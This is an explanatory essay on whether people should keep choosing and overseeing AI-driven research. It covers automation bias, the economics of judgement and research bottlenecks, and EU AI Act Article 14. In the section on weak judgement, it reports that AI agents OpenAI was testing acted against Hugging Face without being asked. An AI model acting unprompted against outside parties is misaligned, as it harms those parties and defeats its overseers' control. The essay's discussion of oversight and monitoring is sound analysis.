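The 2024 meta-analysis found gains where people were better than the AI system. Expertise also seems to protect against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast-cancer assessment with 20 trainee radiologists and found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher level of training. The sample was small, and the cases were written descriptions, not real images.

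The people who gain most from AI help may be the least able to supervise it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the results of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the gains. Supervisors also need expertise in the right field. The physicist Matthew Schwartz could check Claude's physics but tended to agree with it on other subjects.

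People check less when checking takes more effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction required extra work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make the experts abandon right answers more often, but their estimates were further off when they did. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work, so supervisors won't have time to check everything and will have to choose what to check.

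A supervisor who knows only what the agent has reported can catch contradictions in the report, but not a false result that is consistent with the rest. Repeating an experiment, or testing a method on data the agent has never seen, gives the supervisor independent evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations from the AI system help when checking them is much easier than solving the problem, but otherwise they can make people trust the system too much. A proof in Lean meets this condition, but an agent's argument that a research direction is promising usually doesn't.

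*The power to refuse.* A supervisor who can't reject a result or stop a project can't improve either one. But people had the final say in nearly all the systems in the 2024 analysis, and the combinations of people and AI still did worse on average, so this power isn't enough without the other conditions. Supervisors may also be reluctant to use it. Allan Tucker, another professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system may have to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. A researcher who wants to stop an agent's project has a similar problem.

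## What the claim implies for human stewardship

Suppose AI systems really do choose problems badly. It doesn't follow immediately that people must stay in charge of them. Three different arguments can supply the missing step:

- People judge better than the machines do.
- Once machines make the rest of the work cheap, human judgement is the scarce part.
- People have the authority to decide, and they must answer for the results.

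Only the argument from better judgement depends directly on the claim about AI, and it would fail if models became good at choosing questions. The argument from scarcity would then apply only to work that still needed people, and the argument from authority would mostly still hold.

### Do people judge better?

A machine's weakness at a task is a reason to let a person decide only if the person would decide better, and that varies by task. In Anthropic's TASTE test, other researchers agreed with the answer key more often than any model did, so a team that trusts its researchers' standards should let researchers choose. On ArchitectureIQ, the best models outscored the researchers, so by the same reasoning the models should choose the training recipe.

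It also assumes that people improve a system's choices when they step in. In experiments, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

If an agent has to choose between two one-hour experiments, and the researcher who would choose better needs a day to reply, the agent can run both instead of waiting. Human judgement is worth waiting for when experiments are expensive, slow or dangerous, which is more often the case when choosing a problem than when choosing the next test.

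### Judgement as the scarce part of the work

The argument from scarcity comes from economics. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and the things they use with it become more valuable. Economists call such pairs, like printers and ink, complements. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat prediction and judgement as complements. They argue that machine learning has mainly made prediction cheap, where prediction means using known information to fill in what is missing.

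They give judgement a narrow meaning. Someone has to choose an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ, and the payoff, *u*(*x*, θ), depends on both. Prediction provides information about θ, while judgement means finding out *u*, or how good each action would be in each state.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that might be fraudulent. Suppose the bank earns $1 by approving a legitimate payment and loses $90 by approving a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment costs nothing, but refusing a legitimate one costs $9 in lost business. The bank should then approve any payment with less than a 10% chance of fraud. If refusing a legitimate payment costs $29, the limit rises to 25%. If a model estimates a 15% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the payment in the first case and approve it in the second, even though the estimate is equally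 good in both.

A simple version of their model shows why the two are complements. A company can sell its old product, worth 10, or launch a new one. There is a 50% chance that a rival will launch one too. In each case, the company thinks its new product has a 40% chance of being worth 20 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing.

| What the company can find out | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
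| What the rival will do (prediction) | 10 |
| What a launch would be worth in each situation (judgement) | 11.6 |
| Both | 14 |

Perfect prediction is worth nothing here without judgement. The company knows what its rival will do, but still expects only 8 from a launch, so it sells the old product. With judgement alone, it launches when the new product would be worth 20 in both situations, which has a 16% chance. With both prediction and judgement, it launches whenever the new product would be worth 20 in the situation that arises, which raises the expected value by 2.4 over judgement alone.

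The table leaves out the time that judgement takes. Agrawal and colleagues include it and conclude that prediction and judgement are generally complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. If judgement is very easy, however, better prediction can partly replace better judgement, because the company no longer needs to prepare for both situations.

#### What the economists assume

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, so their model isn't evidence that machines can't judge. They thought this assumption was reasonable because AI had no good way to work out what people want. That is less true now that developers train models on people's preferences, as Bao and colleagues did with scientists' ratings of hypotheses.

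Machines can take over judgement without having any of their own. A self-driving car can act alone because people already know what it should do in most situations and can program it to do that. The more often people judge a kind of case, the more examples they leave for a programmer to copy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the "Codifier's Curse", because experts who record what they know help to train their replacements.

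People may hand some decisions to machines even earlier. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb show that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would improve them. They also find that better prediction makes some kinds of human judgement more valuable and others less.

Their later work comes closer to the choice of questions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given situation, from opportunity judgement, which is noticing that something could be started or improved. They model a person who keeps improving a piece of work until no further opportunity comes to mind. The expected value of the whole process is

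*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ)

Here *M* is the net benefit of each improvement, and γ is the chance that a person spots another opportunity. Someone with a γ of 0.5 produces a total benefit of *M*, and someone with a γ of 0.8 produces 4*M*. If a new tool doubles the benefit of each improvement, the first person gains *M* and the second gains 4*M*. People who are good at finding opportunities therefore gain the most from the tool.

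Agrawal and colleagues find that opportunity judgement always complements such tools, but payoff judgement sometimes doesn't. However, the calculation assumes that the tool doesn't find opportunities itself. If the tool raised both people's γ to 0.8, the better judge would lose the advantage. They accept that generative AI provides some of both kinds of judgement, so opportunity judgement is certain to complement a tool only when people still have to find the opportunities.

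#### A bottleneck in a research project

The same argument applies to time. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. They spend 10 choosing what to do, 80 doing it and 10 checking the results. Agents then do the 80 days of work in 8.

| | Choosing | Doing | Checking | Total days | Speedup | People's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
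| Agents do the work | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 3.6 | 71% |
| Agents also choose | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| Agents also check | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 0% |

When agents do only the work between choosing questions and checking results, a 100-day project runs about 3.6 times faster and takes 28 days. Choosing and checking still take people 20 days, so their share of the time rises from 20% to about 71%. Doubling the agents' speed would save 4 more days, while doubling the speed at which people choose and check would save 10.

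Quality can matter as much as time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers work in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so one bad task ruins the rest. If a team chooses problems with a quality of 0.5 and carries out the work with a quality of 0.5, the result has a quality of 0.25. If agents raise the quality of the work to 1, the result rises to 0.5, and any improvement in choosing problems now raises the result by twice as much as before. Gans and Goldfarb also point out that workers can put the time they save into the tasks they still do.

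Something like this has already happened in computer security. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to find them. Repairing them is now the slow part of the work.

Poor taste could limit AI research in a similar way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. This is a rough calculation, and poor taste is only one of the bottlenecks the paper discusses. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow progress.

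#### When machines choose too

If agents took over choosing in the example, the project would take 19 days, and people would spend all their time checking. They would probably also have more to check, since agents that choose their own projects can start many at once.

Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy. They argue that AI agents that can plan and learn are acquiring the judgement that earlier economic models reserved for people. In their account, checking stays scarce because it takes human time and experience, and willingness to accept liability when something goes wrong also stays scarce. Their paper offers a theoretical model of how such a shift could happen, not evidence that it has.

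*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that AI has already made "competent-looking judgment" abundant. A model can rank job applications or write a peer review at almost no cost. Verification, legitimacy and reliable knowledge of where a document came from remain scarce.

Part of this apparent disagreement with Agrawal and colleagues is about the meaning of "judgement". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that people use the word for different things, and it separates out preference-setting, which means specifying goals and payoffs. Deciding whether an employer should value experience over potential is preference-setting, but ranking applicants by the employer's criteria is not. Models could make the ranking almost free, but that would not settle what the employer should value.

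Agents may take over part of the checking too. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. But Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems may share blind spots. If an agent leaves a fault in 10% of its work and a checker independently misses 10% of faults, 1% of the work ends up faulty. If the checker misses all the faults the agent makes, the figure stays at 10%.

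The scarcity of human judgement is a weak basis for stewardship in any case. A company will pay for human judgement while that is the bottleneck, but the bottleneck also gives it a strong reason to look for a replacement. It may also release work without checking it, which Catalini and colleagues argue can be profitable when other people bear most of the damage. So companies may not use human judgement even when it is valuable.

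### Authority and responsibility

Someone who knows you well might correctly predict that you would sell your house for a certain price, but they still can't sell it without asking you. A patient can likewise refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about its chances of success. The right to decide doesn't depend on being the better judge in either case, so a machine would not acquire that right by having excellent judgement.

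How far this applies to research depends on whom the choice affects. Researchers can set a learning rate without consulting the public, but a decision to study one disease before another uses other people's money and affects which patients get a treatment, so those people have a claim to influence it. A model might predict their wishes accurately, but they would still not have agreed to the decision.

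Scientists who accept this argument can still leave some choices to software. Heloise Stevance, an astrophysicist at Oxford, searches for exploding stars with a survey that photographs the sky night after night. She would need a year to compare the pictures from a single night by eye, so software does it. In *Computers can help us to do science*, Stevance argues that scientists still have a duty of care towards present and future colleagues, because decisions made now shape the data those colleagues will inherit. She therefore uses the simplest tool that works, asks why it works and tries to make it fail. She adds that AI can't understand the science for her. A better model would not change that, because she does research to understand nature.

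Responsibility means little, though, if the responsible person can't follow what the system does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a standard called meaningful human control. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to human reasons and people can trace its results to someone who properly understands it, so having a person present is not enough. The paper also cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight required, and that the policies could make flawed systems look legitimate.

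The argument from authority would therefore still hold if models improved, but it would be harder to act on. A supervisor who can't keep up may be blamed for decisions they didn't really make.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

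The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. These have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
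- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

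These duties apply whether or not the overseer judges better than the system. A bank whose credit model outperformed every loan officer would still need someone able to override it. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, apart from the rule on identification. It also does not reserve the choice of research problems for people, since scientific research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

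The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias may do little by itself. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The word "effectively" probably matters more. If Green is right about what people can do, a provider can't make oversight effective just by adding a person and a stop button.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

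### Objections to relying on human judgement

#### Weak judgement can still do harm

People who believe that AI can't choose good questions may feel safer than they should. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. The agents didn't need good research taste to do this. Having people set OpenAI's research priorities didn't prevent it either, because deciding what agents work on doesn't control how they do it.

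Defenders of stewardship can reply that the incident is a reason for more human control. That seems right, but the control needed is different from the kind the original claim suggests. Someone who is good at choosing research problems may know nothing about limiting an agent's access to a network. The relevant measures are restricted permissions, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agents. These become more necessary as agents become able to do more, whether or not their taste improves.

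#### A lasting advantage may never come

People who expect always to be better than AI at choosing problems may not plan for AI catching up. Anthropic says taste and judgement are a human advantage "for now". It suggests that AI may lack taste only for a time, as it once lacked the ability to explain jokes. It also warns that AI able to build its own successors could arrive before most institutions are ready.

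Anthropic does not think the danger depends on machines acquiring taste. It argues that most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI system that did only this work could still speed up research a great deal while people set the direction. So a school or government that waits for proof of machine taste before preparing could wait too long.

Anthropic sells AI systems and has an interest in presenting them as powerful, so its forecast should be treated with some caution. The company also acknowledges that more computing power and data might not give AI the judgement of a great researcher. Handing over decisions too early would also be harmful, especially if people lost the skills they needed to take them back. But many preparations would be useful even if AI judgement never improved, including better ways to check results, regular practice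 without AI and clear rules about who can stop a system.

#### Human choice may cost discoveries

People also reject good ideas. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, so few were looking for the counterexample that OpenAI's model found. If scientists also prefer ideas that resemble their own, as Bao and colleagues think, requiring a person to approve every project could filter out the most original ones.

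The loss could be large even if most of the rejected ideas are bad. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and a success would be worth $100,000. The test is worth running if the idea has more than a 1% chance of working, but a reviewer who looks for ideas that will probably work would turn down nearly all such proposals. Without running the test, nobody would notice the mistake.

People can set the aims and limits of AI research without choosing every project. A mathematics department could let agents pursue any conjecture they liked within a fixed budget, because a failed proof harms nobody and software can check many proofs. A hospital could let agents propose any treatment but not start a trial, since patients would bear the risk. Such limits would still prevent some discoveries, particularly in medicine, where the strangest proposals may also be the hardest to approve. Whether to accept that loss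 depends partly on how much risk patients should bear, which people would still have to decide even if they could better predict which treatments work.
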